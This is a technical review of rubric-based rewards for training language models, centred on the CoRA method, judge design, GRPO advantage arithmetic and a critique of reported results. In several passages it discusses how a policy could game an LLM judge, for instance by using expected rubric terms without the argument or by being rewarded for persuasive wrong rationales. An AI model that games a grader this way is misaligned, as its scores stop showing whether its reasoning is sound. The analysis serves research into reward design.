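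A rationale that stops at 780 would look complete because it uses the right formula, the right patient data and correct arithmetic. A judge with no information about partial correction would have little basis for marking it down. The rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer assigns 9 of its 22 positive points to two items, one for recommending about 150 mEq and one for explaining why the first dose is partial.

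This also shows that a rubric can contain the correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues' judge doesn't read the reference answer when it applies the rubric, but the rubric states the dose. CoRA's general axes contain no such information, so they keep the answer from the judge but also give it no list of things to look for.

Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect of references by training Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others.

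| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge the reference answer is worth 7.8 points in the first two rows. Giving it to the rubric's writer is worth 3.9 points in the next two (32.0 and 35.9). The judge had no separate reference answer in either of those two rows, so they don't test the effect of hiding the answer from the judge.

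The choice of rubric writer mattered almost as much as the reference. In another set of runs without references, scores ranged from 31.1% with rubrics by Qwen-32B-Instruct to 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o. Gunjal and colleagues don't report error margins for any of these scores, so small differences are weak evidence. For instance, they call even their weakest rubric method significantly better than rating against a reference, but its lead in the table is 0.3 points.

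A model-written reference can sometimes replace a human one. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model synthesizes a "pseudo-reference" answer and then writes a rubric from it. With three models, training with these rubrics worked better than training with a judge that checked whether responses matched the pseudo-reference. For two of the three, it worked about as well as training with physicians' rubrics. So lacking a gold answer may lower scores by less than the 3.9 points above, at least where a model can write a decent answer itself.

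All these experiments score whole medical responses. None measures whether a judge with a reference is better at finding gaps in a rationale for a multiple-choice answer, which is what CoRA would need.

Zhou and colleagues tested something closer to that task. They had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions, again without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while stronger ones might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

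When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for wrong solutions, GPT-4o's advantage shrank on solutions from strong models, and also on the hardest and easiest problems. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges should do better on the same solutions. But newer policies also write more convincing wrong solutions, so the gap between judge and policy may matter more than the judge's age.

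CoRA's answer check would catch those wrong answers anyway. Only the judge can catch flawed reasoning behind a right answer, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test such reasoning. Still, a judge that overlooks a missing case when the omission leads to a wrong answer will probably also overlook one when the answer is right.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. They found that judges had trouble grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with human annotators looked high. The quality of the reference also mattered, as Qwen 2.5 7B with better references agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did with synthetic ones.

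That advice suits a judge that grades correctness. For a judge of support, it would fix the lack of knowledge but bring back the risk of outcome bias. One way to avoid both problems is to give the judge facts that bear on the reasoning but withhold the final answer. Xiong and colleagues try to do this with their background evidence, which they say makes the judge less likely to misjudge a rationale because it lacks knowledge. How well this works depends on what the evidence contains, and they don't compare results with and without it.

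### Giving the judge what the policy cannot see

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) instead give the judge a source passage that contains the relevant information, and the policy has to answer without seeing it. They compare the judge to an examiner with an answer key.

The training data come from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents in a collection derived from the U.S. Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B analyzes each document's main contribution, concepts and style of reasoning, then writes questions about it, each with a passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The questions must make sense to a reader who doesn't have the document. A later step adds expected terms and hints for checking each criterion.

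During training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only the question and writes 32 responses. The judge receives the question, one response, the passage and the rubric. It gives each criterion a score between 0 and the criterion's weight, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum. If a program can't read the judge's output, the reward is 0. The judge is GPT-OSS-20B, which CoRA also uses, so the two methods differ mainly in what they give the judge. They also differ in scale, since one update here uses 64 questions and 2,048 judged responses, compared with about 1,600 in an entire CoRA training run.

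Bhattarai and colleagues also explain why a rubric can reduce noise in the reward. Suppose the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance τ². If criterion *j* has a share αⱼ of the total weight, the variance of the error in the reward is

$$\tau^2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

With eight equally weighted criteria, that is one-eighth of τ². But the errors aren't independent if they have a common cause. A judge that can't identify why the first dose of bicarbonate should be partial could wrongly approve the dose, the facts and the logic, and averaging wouldn't remove the mistake. A passage that explains the reason could prevent all three errors.

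After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions, compared with 26.1% for the original model and 41.8% for a version trained to imitate answers from the same collection. The policy also improved on four benchmarks that don't come from these documents.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% |
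| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA Diamond (harder subset) | 24.24% | 32.32% |

The benchmarks have gold answers, so their results deserve more weight than the 71.7%, which comes from the same judge model that gave the rewards in training. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The large gains on GPQA also need some caution, because the original model scored about as well as random guessing on its four-option questions. Training may have improved the model's science reasoning or its handling of this kind of question. All the results come from a single training run, without error margins or a comparison with human graders.

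More importantly for CoRA, no run used the same judge and rubric without the passage, so the improvement could come from the passage, the question-specific rubrics, the amount of training, or some combination. The method also doesn't separate a rationale from a committed answer, so it can't show whether the extra information biases a judge's assessment of the reasoning.

The passage should help most when a response leaves something out. The criteria list the required elements and the passage explains them, so the judge doesn't have to work out what a good answer would contain. But a response could lose points for reaching a sound conclusion by a route the passage doesn't mention. A policy might also earn credit by using the expected terms without making the argument.

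The table below compares the main ways to divide information between the answer check and the judge. The entries for which flaws each design can catch are partly inferences, because none of these studies tested all the designs on the same set of flawed rationales.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | Wrong answers | Any flaw in the reasoning behind a right answer |
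| Answer check plus a judge without the key (Xiong and colleagues) | Wrong answers, and contradictions, false claims and gaps that the judge can recognize unaided | Gaps that need knowledge the judge lacks, especially on hard questions |
| Judge with only the gold option | Wrong answers, including persuasive ones | Flaws behind right answers, which it may treat leniently |
| Judge with a full reference answer (Krumdick and colleagues) | Wrong answers and important content missing from the response | Valid alternatives to the reference, and errors in the reference itself |
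| Judge with a question-specific rubric written from a reference (Gunjal and colleagues) | Omissions that the rubric lists | Omissions that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate |
| Judge with a source passage and rubric, both hidden from the policy (Bhattarai and colleagues) | Missing elements and claims that conflict with the passage | Sound reasoning that goes beyond the passage, and expected terms used without an argument |

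## Turning rubric scores into a training update

CoRA computes a single reward, R, for each response from three measurements. A is 1 if the committed answer matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Q is the judge's rationale-support score, and C is the policy's confidence in its committed answer. GRPO then compares the rewards of eight responses to the same question, which can turn a reward difference of a few hundredths into a full-strength update.

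### Reading confidence from option probabilities

Xiong and colleagues don't ask the policy how sure it is. They take the response up to the point where it names its final option letter and look at the probability that the policy assigns to each possible letter there. The options run from A to D for OpenBookQA and from A to E for MedQA and MathQA. If s_ℓ is the log-probability of letter ℓ and y is the letter the policy chose, then

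$$C = \frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_{\ell} \exp(s_\ell)}$$

The quantity C is the chosen letter's share of the total probability assigned to the option letters. Suppose the policy assigns 0.76 to the chosen letter, B, 0.04 to the other option letters combined, and 0.20 to everything else. Then C is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95.

C is measured after the rationale, so it depends on what the policy has just written. A rationale that ends by naming an option makes that option's letter nearly certain, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The published calibration figures suggest that C is usually high. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so if a model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus this error. On MedQA, mean confidence before training would then be about 90% for Qwen2.5 7B, 97% for Ministral 3 8B and 99% for Gemma 2 9B. The examples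 below use C = 0.95.

### From support and confidence to a reward

The formula first combines Q and C into an alignment score, T:

$$T = \mathrm{clip}\big(0.6Q + 0.4C - 0.6\max(C-Q,0) - 0.4\max(Q-C,0),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of support and confidence. The other two are penalties, one for confidence that exceeds support and one for support that exceeds confidence. The penalty for excess confidence has a larger weight because Xiong and colleagues mainly want to reduce confident answers with weak support. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

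Only one penalty can apply at a time, so the formula simplifies to

$$T = \begin{cases} 1.2Q - 0.2C & \text{if } C \ge Q \\ 0.2Q + 0.8C & \text{if } Q \ge C \end{cases}$$

If the policy is more confident than its rationale justifies, T depends almost entirely on Q and falls slightly as confidence rises. If the rationale justifies more confidence than the policy has, T rises with confidence. The clip changes T only when Q is less than a sixth of C.

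The reward is then

$$R = A(1 + 0.2T) - 0.2(1-A)C - 0.1\max(C-Q,0)$$

A right answer earns 1 point plus up to 0.2 for alignment. A wrong answer loses up to 0.2, depending on how confident the policy was. Both also lose a tenth of any amount by which confidence exceeds support.

| Response at C = 0.95 | Credit for a right answer | Penalty for a confident wrong answer | Penalty for confidence above support | R |
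|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, Q = 1 | 1.192 | 0 | 0 | 1.192 |
| Right, Q = 0.5 | 1.082 | 0 | −0.045 | 1.037 |
| Wrong, Q = 0.925 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.0025 | −0.1925 |
| Wrong, Q = 0.5 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.045 | −0.235 |

The third row could be the argument from five values that n² + n + 41 is always prime, if the judge deducts only half a mark for coherence and nothing else.

When confidence is at least as high as support and the clip doesn't apply, substituting T into R gives 1 + 0.34Q − 0.14C for a right answer and 0.10Q − 0.30C for a wrong one. Better support raises the reward in both cases, but by less than a third as much when the answer is wrong. The increase for wrong answers comes entirely from the last term of the formula, because the formula multiplies the alignment score T by A, which is 0 when the answer is wrong.

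For a right answer, the reward R is highest when confidence C equals support Q. With Q at 0.7, for example, R is 1.14 when C is 0.7, 1.105 when C is 0.95 and 1.108 when C is 0.5. For a wrong answer, lower confidence always earns a higher reward. But GRPO treats C as part of a fixed score, so training can't adjust confidence directly. It can only make some rationales and option letters more likely than others.

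Correctness outweighs everything else. A right answer always earns at least 0.9, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

A response with no readable answer counts as wrong and gets Q = 0, but it has no chosen letter from which to compute C. Xiong and colleagues don't say what value of C they use in this case. If they set C to 0, the reward is 0, which is higher than the reward for a readable wrong answer. In a group without any right answers, the update would then make the policy more likely to omit its answer. Setting C to 1 would avoid this by making the reward −0.3.

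### What happens in a group of eight

Xiong and colleagues use groups of eight but don't give the formula that turns rewards into advantages. The calculations below assume the standard formula, with 8 in the denominator of the variance, and a C of 0.95 for every response.

| Group | Response | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Half right | Right, Q = 1 (four) | +1.00 |
| | Wrong, Q = 0.925 (two) | −0.97 |
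| | Wrong, Q = 0.5 (two) | −1.03 |
| One wrong | Right, Q = 1 (six) | +0.42 |
| | Right, Q = 0.5 (one) | +0.08 |
| | Wrong, Q = 0.925 (one) | −2.63 |
| All right | Right, Q = 1 (seven) | +0.38 |
| | Right, Q = 0.5 (one) | −2.65 |
| All wrong, evenly split | Wrong, Q = 0.925 (four) | +1.00 |
| | Wrong, Q = 0.5 (four) | −1.00 |
| All wrong, one persuasive | Wrong, Q = 0.925 (one) | +2.65 |
| | Wrong, Q = 0.5 (seven) | −0.38 |

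In the half-right group, the update discourages wrong responses almost equally, however persuasive their rationales are. The mean reward is 0.489 and the standard deviation is 0.703, so the reward gap of 0.0425 between the more and less persuasive wrong responses is only 0.06 after dividing by the standard deviation.

Mixed groups also limit how much the judge's scores can discourage bad reasoning behind right answers. Even one wrong response among the eight can lower the mean enough that a right answer with Q = 0.5 still has a positive advantage. The policy then becomes slightly more likely to repeat the poorly supported rationale. In the earlier toy example, which weighted the answer check and the rubric equally, the flawed response got −0.17 even though one of the other responses was wrong. CoRA gives support less weight, so it discourages this kind of flaw mainly in groups where every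 answer is right.

In the group where all eight answers are right, an answer check would give every response the same reward and produce no update. CoRA strongly discourages the one response with weak support, as intended.

The same mechanism causes trouble in the all-wrong groups. An answer check alone would produce no update here either, but CoRA's last term creates a small difference between the rewards. In the evenly split group, the rewards are −0.1925 and −0.235, with a mean of −0.21375 and a standard deviation of 0.02125. Each response is one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update pushes the policy toward the wrong rationale that the judge found more convincing, as strongly as it pushes toward the right answers in the half-right group.

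Reducing the 0.1 in the reward formula to, say, 0.01 wouldn't prevent this. The gap and the standard deviation would both be ten times smaller, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the gap is about as small as the constant.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, this scaling keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

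*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) identifies the same problem in training models to recommend items. The reward can be the share of people who named an item on the model's list. If only one list in a group contains a match, that list gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. In one of the paper's training runs with this reward, the policy drifted very far from its starting point after about 850 steps. But a different model trained successfully once the method also controlled the length of its lists, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

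The share of all-wrong groups depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the policy has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight responses will be wrong about 17% of the time. At 10%, this rises to 43%. Qwen2.5 7B answered 46.6% of the MedQA test questions correctly before training. If it had the same chance on every question, fewer than 1% of groups would be all wrong. If it always answered some questions correctly and never the others, 53% of groups would be all wrong. The true share is between these two figures, but Xiong and colleagues don't report it.

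Encouraging the better-supported of two wrong responses is sometimes reasonable. A medical rationale may contain correct facts and mostly correct inferences, with an error only at the last step. CoRA can give credit for that progress, while an answer check gives none. This argument is weaker in mathematics, where a wrong answer implies a flawed rationale.

The assumption of equal confidence also matters, because the reward for a wrong answer falls by 0.3 for each unit by which confidence exceeds support. If the policy's confidence had been below about 0.81 with the weaker rationale in the all-wrong group, that rationale's reward would have exceeded −0.1925 and the ranking would have reversed. A persuasive rationale can therefore lose its advantage if it also makes the policy more confident in a wrong answer. But if confidence is as high as the calibration figures suggest, few responses will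 fall below that threshold.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), would have a larger effect. The advantages in the evenly split all-wrong group would be about +0.02 and −0.02, compared with about +0.70 for the right answers in the half-right group. This change would also weaken the useful signal in all-right groups. Using 7 instead of 8 as the divisor in the variance, as a derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, would make little difference, giving advantages of +0.94 and −0.94.

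The advantages determine the direction of the update, but they don't fully determine how far the policy moves. GRPO limits how much one update can raise any token's probability, and CoRA adds a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the policy. Both slow the policy's drift toward persuasive wrong rationales but don't reverse it.

### When the judge scores every response alike

If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the score doesn't affect their ranking. *Correct Is Not Enough* proves this for its method, TraceLift, which combines task success with a quality score. The proof works because GRPO advantages don't change when you add the same number to every reward in a group or multiply every reward by the same positive number. Adding a number raises the mean by that number, so the differences from the mean stay the same. Multiplying scales those differences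 and the standard deviation equally, so their ratio stays the same.

In TraceLift, a second model uses the rationale to complete the task. Let q be its chance of success with the rationale and q₀ its chance without one. If the judge gives every rationale a quality score of c, the expected reward is

$$0.5(1+c)\,q - 0.5c\,q_0$$

Within a group, c and q₀ are constants, so the formula multiplies q by a positive number and subtracts a constant. It therefore ranks the responses in the same order as q alone would.

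CoRA reaches the same limit if Q and C each have the same value across all eight responses. All right answers then get one reward and all wrong answers get a lower one, so the advantages match those from an answer check.

If C varies, though, CoRA doesn't reduce to an answer check, even if the judge gives every rationale full marks. In that case, a right answer earns 1.04 + 0.16C and a wrong one earns −0.2C. When every answer in a group is right, GRPO will scale up the differences in confidence and encourage the most confident responses, however good or bad their reasoning is. With a judge this lenient, CoRA rewards the model for being confident when right and unsure when wrong, which may improve calibration but doesn't improve rationales.

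Judges can come close to this limit in practice. When *Correct Is Not Enough* used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a prompted judge during training, 573 of 600 logged samples received a perfect score. If the scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only perfect scores. CoRA may have a milder version of this problem. Its training judge gave Ministral 3 8B's MathQA rationales an average score of 0.945 before training, which leaves little room to distinguish good rationales from better ones.

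So the judge has the least influence when it gives every response the same score, and the most when its scores differ but the answer check's don't. The size of the difference then hardly matters. If every answer in a group is correct, and the judge scores half the responses 0.90 and the other half 0.925, the advantages are again −1 and +1, even if the gap is only a judging error.

### Other ways to combine criteria

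Because GRPO rescales the rewards, the method of combining criteria affects training mainly through how it ranks the responses. Most methods use some form of weighted sum, which can give the same total to different sets of verdicts. A rationale with a fatal gap can therefore tie with a complete one that loses as many points on minor criteria.

A simpler option is to count how many rubric checkpoints a response meets. *AutoRubric: Rubric-Based Generative Rewards for Faithful Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which is unrelated to Rao and Callison-Burch's similarly named framework, uses this approach to train models that reason about images. Each problem has its own list of checkpoints that a sound solution should contain. The rubric reward is the fraction that the response meets, and the method uses it alongside a reward for the right answer. The checkpoints state what the reasoning requires,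 so the judge can work from the text without looking at the image.

Counting how many question-specific checkpoints a response meets can penalize gaps much more heavily. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is always odd, the checkpoints might be factoring n² + n into n(n + 1), noting that one factor is even, and adding 41 to get an odd number. A response that only checks five values meets none of these checkpoints and scores 0, whereas CoRA's rubric could give it 0.85 or more. The improvement comes from the question-specific checkpoints rather than from the counting. But the same list would unfairly penalize a valid proof that treats odd and even n separately and never factors the expression.

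A veto is a stricter way to prevent strengths from offsetting a serious flaw. In *V-Rubrics*, meeting a positive criterion earns partial credit according to its importance, but other criteria describe specific pitfalls. If the judge confirms that a response has fallen into one, the response loses both its rubric credit and its credit for the right answer. If generalizing from examples were a listed pitfall, the five-value argument would earn nothing even when its answer was right. The veto works only if someone has anticipated the pitfall and the judge notices it, and a false alarm cancels the credit for a sound response.

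Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. Test designers have long known that some questions are harder than others and that some separate strong students from weak ones better. The method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), applies the same idea to rubric criteria. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and a response of quality z meets it with probability

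$$P = \Phi\big(a(z - b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. RRT looks at all the yes-or-no verdicts for a response and finds the value of z that best explains them, starting from the assumption that most responses are near average. That value becomes the GRPO reward. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and the criterion, and training updates the network as the policy changes.

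In a rubric with two equally weighted criteria, an average response might meet the first half the time (b = 0) and the second only about 2% of the time (b = 2). A response that meets just one criterion gets half the points either way. With a = 1 and a standard normal prior, RRT gives 0.43 to a response that meets only the easier criterion and 0.62 to one that meets only the harder one, because meeting a criterion that most responses fail is strong evidence of quality.

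This causes two problems when reasoning is incomplete. First, failing a hard criterion lowers the estimate only slightly, in this example from 0.51 to 0.43 for a response that meets the easier criterion. If most responses leave out a necessary step, RRT will treat the criterion that checks for it as hard and barely penalize the omission. Second, if the judge wrongly credits a response that meets neither criterion, the estimate rises from −0.52 to 0.62 when the mistake is on the hard criterion, but only to 0.43 when it is on the easier one. RRT also assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, which doesn't fit a fluent rationale with a fatal gap well.

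Yazdani and colleagues tested how well RRT handles judging errors by corrupting verdicts and comparing the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. When the errors affected only some of the criteria, RRT's advantages stayed closer to the clean ones than those from a plain count of criteria met. The plain count did slightly better when errors were spread evenly over all criteria or when the judge's leniency depended on response length. The length result is more relevant here because LLM judges are known to give longer responses too much credit.

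The training experiments used rubrics from four medical, scientific and general datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, training on weighted points produced responses that met 73.4% of the criteria on average, and RRT raised this by 1.7 percentage points. On the hard and very hard criteria in two of the datasets, the gains were larger, at 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. But with two other policies, RRT performed about the same as weighted points (0.2 percentage points lower on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 higher on Llama-3.1-8B).

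Each condition had only one training run, so a difference of 1.7 points could partly reflect chance. The scores also measure how many rubric criteria a response meets, which doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts were right. The formula alone may not explain the gain. When Yazdani and colleagues set the difficulties from observed pass rates and gave every criterion the same discrimination, RRT did about as well as weighted points. The improvement appeared when the network predicted both difficulty and discrimination from the text.

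The case for using RRT to reduce judging is stronger. RRT can estimate which criteria would reveal the most about the current responses and have the judge check only those. With half the criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of the weighted-points method with all of them. The weighted-points method scored 2.3 points lower when it used a random half. On two datasets, checking half the criteria cut judging time by about 49% and the total time for each training step by 24% to 29%.

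All these methods give a response one overall reward, and standard GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in it. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the reward among the tokens. When the judge decides that a response meets a criterion, the method uses the judge model's gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to that decision. Each token receives a share of the criterion's weight proportional to its estimated contribution, and its return is its own share plus the shares of all later tokens. If a reward of 0.6 is split among three tokens as 0.06, 0.42 and 0.12, their returns are 0.60, 0.54 and 0.12.

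Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, when trained with this approach, compared with 65.9 with ordinary GRPO. The judge during training was a frozen copy of the original policy, but a stronger model graded the test, so the result is less likely to reflect the training judge's preferences.

Assigning credit to tokens could help the policy learn which sentence satisfied a criterion. It is less useful for omissions, because no token marks where a missing step should have been. If the judge detects the gap, the response gets no credit for that criterion. If the judge misses it, Zhang and colleagues' method credits the words that led it to mark the criterion as met.

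## What training on rationale quality has achieved

The simplest test of CoRA's reward is to compare two copies of a model, one trained with the full reward and one trained with an answer check alone. Xiong and colleagues do this for three open-weight models (Ministral 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on all three datasets, which gives nine settings.

In each setting, the policy trains once through 200 questions and then answers 500 new ones. The fairest baseline is answer-only GRPO, which uses the same training setup, so any systematic difference should come from the reward. The other two baselines are the untuned model and a supervised version that learns to imitate 200 examples containing rationales and answers. Those examples all come from questions the untuned model already answered correctly, whereas the GRPO versions train on a random sample.

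For the evaluation, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B join the training judge, GPT-OSS 20B, and receive the same information.

The main new measure is the *alignment error*, the average distance between the policy's confidence C and the rationale-support score Q:

$$E_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |C_i - Q_i|$$

If the policy is 95% confident in an answer and the rationale scores 0.70, that response contributes 0.25. The formula doesn't include correctness.

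The table gives percentages for answer-only GRPO first and CoRA second, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Lower is better for both kinds of error.

| Dataset | Policy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Q | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | Ministral 3 8B | 79.8 → 80.2 | 7.88 → 6.58 | 97.12 → 98.18 | 4.55 → 1.65 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 → 76.4 | 13.94 → 11.09 | 87.82 → 91.57 | 10.28 → 9.53 |
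| | Gemma 2 9B | 61.8 → 63.4 | 29.90 → 25.60 | 83.86 → 89.96 | 15.73 → 11.28 |
| MedQA | Ministral 3 8B | 66.8 → 64.6 | 30.37 → 31.91 | 95.65 → 94.99 | 5.79 → 5.08 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4 → 52.0 | 35.17 → 39.72 | 74.77 → 79.87 | 22.31 → 20.29 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 54.6 → 55.6 | 43.28 → 42.22 | 82.63 → 94.47 | 16.91 → 6.02 |
| OpenBookQA | Ministral 3 8B | 86.4 → 87.4 | 11.54 → 11.72 | 95.91 → 96.09 | 4.59 → 3.66 |
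| | Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6 → 86.0 | 10.73 → 11.89 | 90.90 → 94.65 | 9.46 → 5.65 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 → 84.0 | 14.52 → 14.14 | 92.14 → 92.60 | 7.59 → 7.29 |

### Accuracy and calibration

CoRA is more accurate than answer-only GRPO in five settings and less accurate in four, with an average advantage of 0.2 percentage points. With 500 test questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between methods can be estimated a little more precisely, because both versions answer the same questions. If they differed in correctness on 15% of them, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. The largest gap, 3.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B on OpenBookQA, would then be two standard errors, which isn't surprising for the largest of nine comparisons.

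These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Training also involves chance, so a second run could rank the methods differently. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets are small and recommend larger runs with multiple random seeds. These results show no clear gain or loss in accuracy from adding the rationale score.

CoRA improves calibration on MathQA, where it has the lowest calibration error of the four methods for every policy. On MedQA, answer-only GRPO is better calibrated for two of the three policies. The larger gap is for Qwen2.5 7B, where answer-only GRPO has a calibration error of 35.17% and CoRA has 39.72%. Just over half of that gap comes from CoRA's lower accuracy. Assuming that both versions are overconfident throughout, the rest comes from CoRA leaving the model about 2 points more confident. CoRA's reward is meant to discourage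 such overconfidence, which is worst on MedQA. No version is close to calibrated there, and the lowest calibration error is about 30%.

CoRA also has the best Brier score, another measure of calibration, in seven of the nine settings. Xiong and colleagues define this score as the squared difference between the model's confidence in its committed answer and that answer's correctness (1 or 0), averaged over all questions. Some of the published values are inconsistent with this definition. The untuned Gemma 2 9B has a Brier score of 93.86% on MedQA, where it gets 48.2% of the questions wrong. Wrong answers can contribute at most 48.2 points to the score, so the rest would have to come from right answers. The model's average confidence in those answers would then have to be below 12%, which would make its calibration error far higher than the reported 46.86%.

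The values do fit another common version of the score, which sums the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. A fully confident wrong answer then scores 2, because the model is wrong about both the option it chose and the correct one. With 48.2% of answers wrong, the score would be about 96%. If Xiong and colleagues used this version throughout, their ranking of the methods still holds, but the scores are about twice as high as their definition would give.

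### The alignment results

CoRA does best on alignment error. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, it beats answer-only GRPO in all nine settings, and only the supervised version of Ministral 3 8B on OpenBookQA does better than CoRA. With each of the other two judges, CoRA beats answer-only GRPO in seven of the nine.

The two exceptions, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA, are the same for both judges. This is odd because GPT-OSS 20B supplied the rewards for CoRA's training, yet it gives both policies a higher average Q after answer-only training than after CoRA (83.89% against 82.17% for Ministral, and 64.89% against 63.78% for Qwen). Training on 200 questions may be too little to raise the score that the reward targets.

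Xiong and colleagues' abstract says that CoRA reduces alignment error "by up to 26.51%", but this figure is closer to a typical result than to a maximum. It matches the reduction in mean alignment error across the three policies on MathQA, from 10.19% with answer-only GRPO to 7.49% with CoRA, according to the Llama judge. The same calculation gives reductions of 30.3% on MedQA and 23.3% on OpenBookQA. Several of the paper's other results show larger reductions. For Gemma 2 9B on MedQA, the error falls by 67% compared with the untuned model, from 18.31% to 6.02%.

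The figures for Ministral 3 8B on MathQA need more caution because they are inconsistent. The average distance between C and Q can't be smaller than the distance between their averages, so an average Q of 98.18% and an alignment error of 1.65% mean CoRA's average confidence must be at least 96.5%. But by the same logic, an accuracy of 80.2% and a calibration error of 6.58% mean it can't be above 86.8%. Perhaps responses without a readable answer count as wrong for accuracy but are excluded from the other averages.

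The 64% fall in Ministral's alignment error on MathQA is weak evidence until someone explains the mismatch. The mismatch also affects the untuned model, so it weakens the earlier calculation that this model's wrong MathQA answers scored at least 0.88 for support. That calculation assumed that accuracy and Q described the same responses.

### What improved for Gemma 2 9B on MedQA

With the Llama judge, the largest relative improvement over answer-only GRPO is for Gemma 2 9B on MedQA, where the alignment error falls from 16.91% to 6.02%. A model can reduce this error by becoming less confident when its reasoning is weak, or by writing rationales that the judge scores more highly.

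Gemma's improvement came almost entirely from higher scores. Its average Q rose from 82.63% after answer-only training to 94.47% after CoRA, while its average confidence barely changed, from 97.9% to 97.8%. The confidence figures are estimated as before, by adding the calibration error to the accuracy.

Confidence didn't fall much elsewhere either. By the same calculation, it fell by about 3 to 4 points for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on MathQA. Leaving aside Ministral's inconsistent MathQA figures, it fell by less than 1 point in three of the other settings and rose in three, by as much as 4.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B on OpenBookQA.

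Higher scores would be good news if they came from better reasoning. Accuracy offers only a rough check, and it rose by just 1 point, or five questions out of 500. The support scores for wrong answers are more revealing. After CoRA, Gemma gets 44.4% of the MedQA questions wrong. Even if every right answer had a perfect Q, the wrong ones would need an average of at least

$$\frac{0.9447 - 0.556}{0.444} \approx 0.875$$

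to produce the overall average. The other judges are stricter, so their minimums are lower.

| Judge | Average Q, answer-only GRPO | Average Q, CoRA | Minimum average Q for CoRA's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.63% | 94.47% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 74.63% | 84.09% | 64.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (also the training judge) | 72.01% | 78.72% | 52.1% |

If right answers lost any marks, wrong answers must have scored above these minimums. With the Llama judge, CoRA also appears to have raised the scores of wrong answers. After answer-only training, all responses together averaged 82.63%. Wrong answers presumably scored no better than right ones, so they averaged at most that, about 5 points below their minimum after CoRA.

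Gemma has near-total confidence in almost every answer, and the Llama judge scores its rationales as well supported even when the answer is wrong. Confidence and apparent support therefore do little to help CoRA's intended users find the 44.4% of answers that are wrong. The alignment error doesn't reveal this failure, because a model with full confidence in every answer and a perfect Q for every rationale would have an alignment error of zero, however many answers were wrong.

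Xiong and colleagues could reply that their rubric measures support rather than correctness, so a high Q for a wrong medical answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

This reply is weaker for exam questions, which usually include details that make one option the best fit. A wrong choice often involves a false medical claim, a misapplied fact or a neglected detail. The rubric should catch some of these flaws, because its two MedQA axes cover medical facts and their clinical application, each worth 12.5 points of Q. The Llama judge deducted an average of no more than about 12.5 points from wrong answers, the same as for an answer that fails one of those axes and gets full marks on everything else.

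The training judge's scores are easier to defend, since with a minimum of 52.1% it could still have found serious flaws in many wrong answers. But the judges' disagreement is also a problem. For the same CoRA responses, the average Q is almost 16 points higher with Llama 3.1 70B than with GPT-OSS 20B, a larger difference than the improvement any of the judges recorded. Without human ratings of the same rationales, there is no way to know which judge is more accurate.

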